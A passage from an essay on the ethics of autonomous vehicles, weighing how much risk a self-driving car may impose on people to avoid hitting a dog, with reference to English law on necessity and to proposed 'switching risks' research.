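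This doesn't remove the conflict completely, since any positive weight for dogs lets a car impose some risk on a person to save one. Harris points out that English law doesn't accept necessity as a defence to murder, even for someone who kills an innocent person to save others. Saving a dog would be a much worse excuse. But deliberately killing someone is very different from slightly raising a risk. Few people would say that a car violates its passenger's rights by braking for a dog and adding a one-in-a-million risk of a bruise, but many would say it violates the woman's rights by swerving and giving her a 5% chance of a broken spine.

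The acceptable limit lies between these, and neither the Convention nor moral theory gives a figure. Switching risks could help in setting it, especially if the researchers include pedestrians and cyclists, who would bear much of the risk, as well as people who expect to own the cars.
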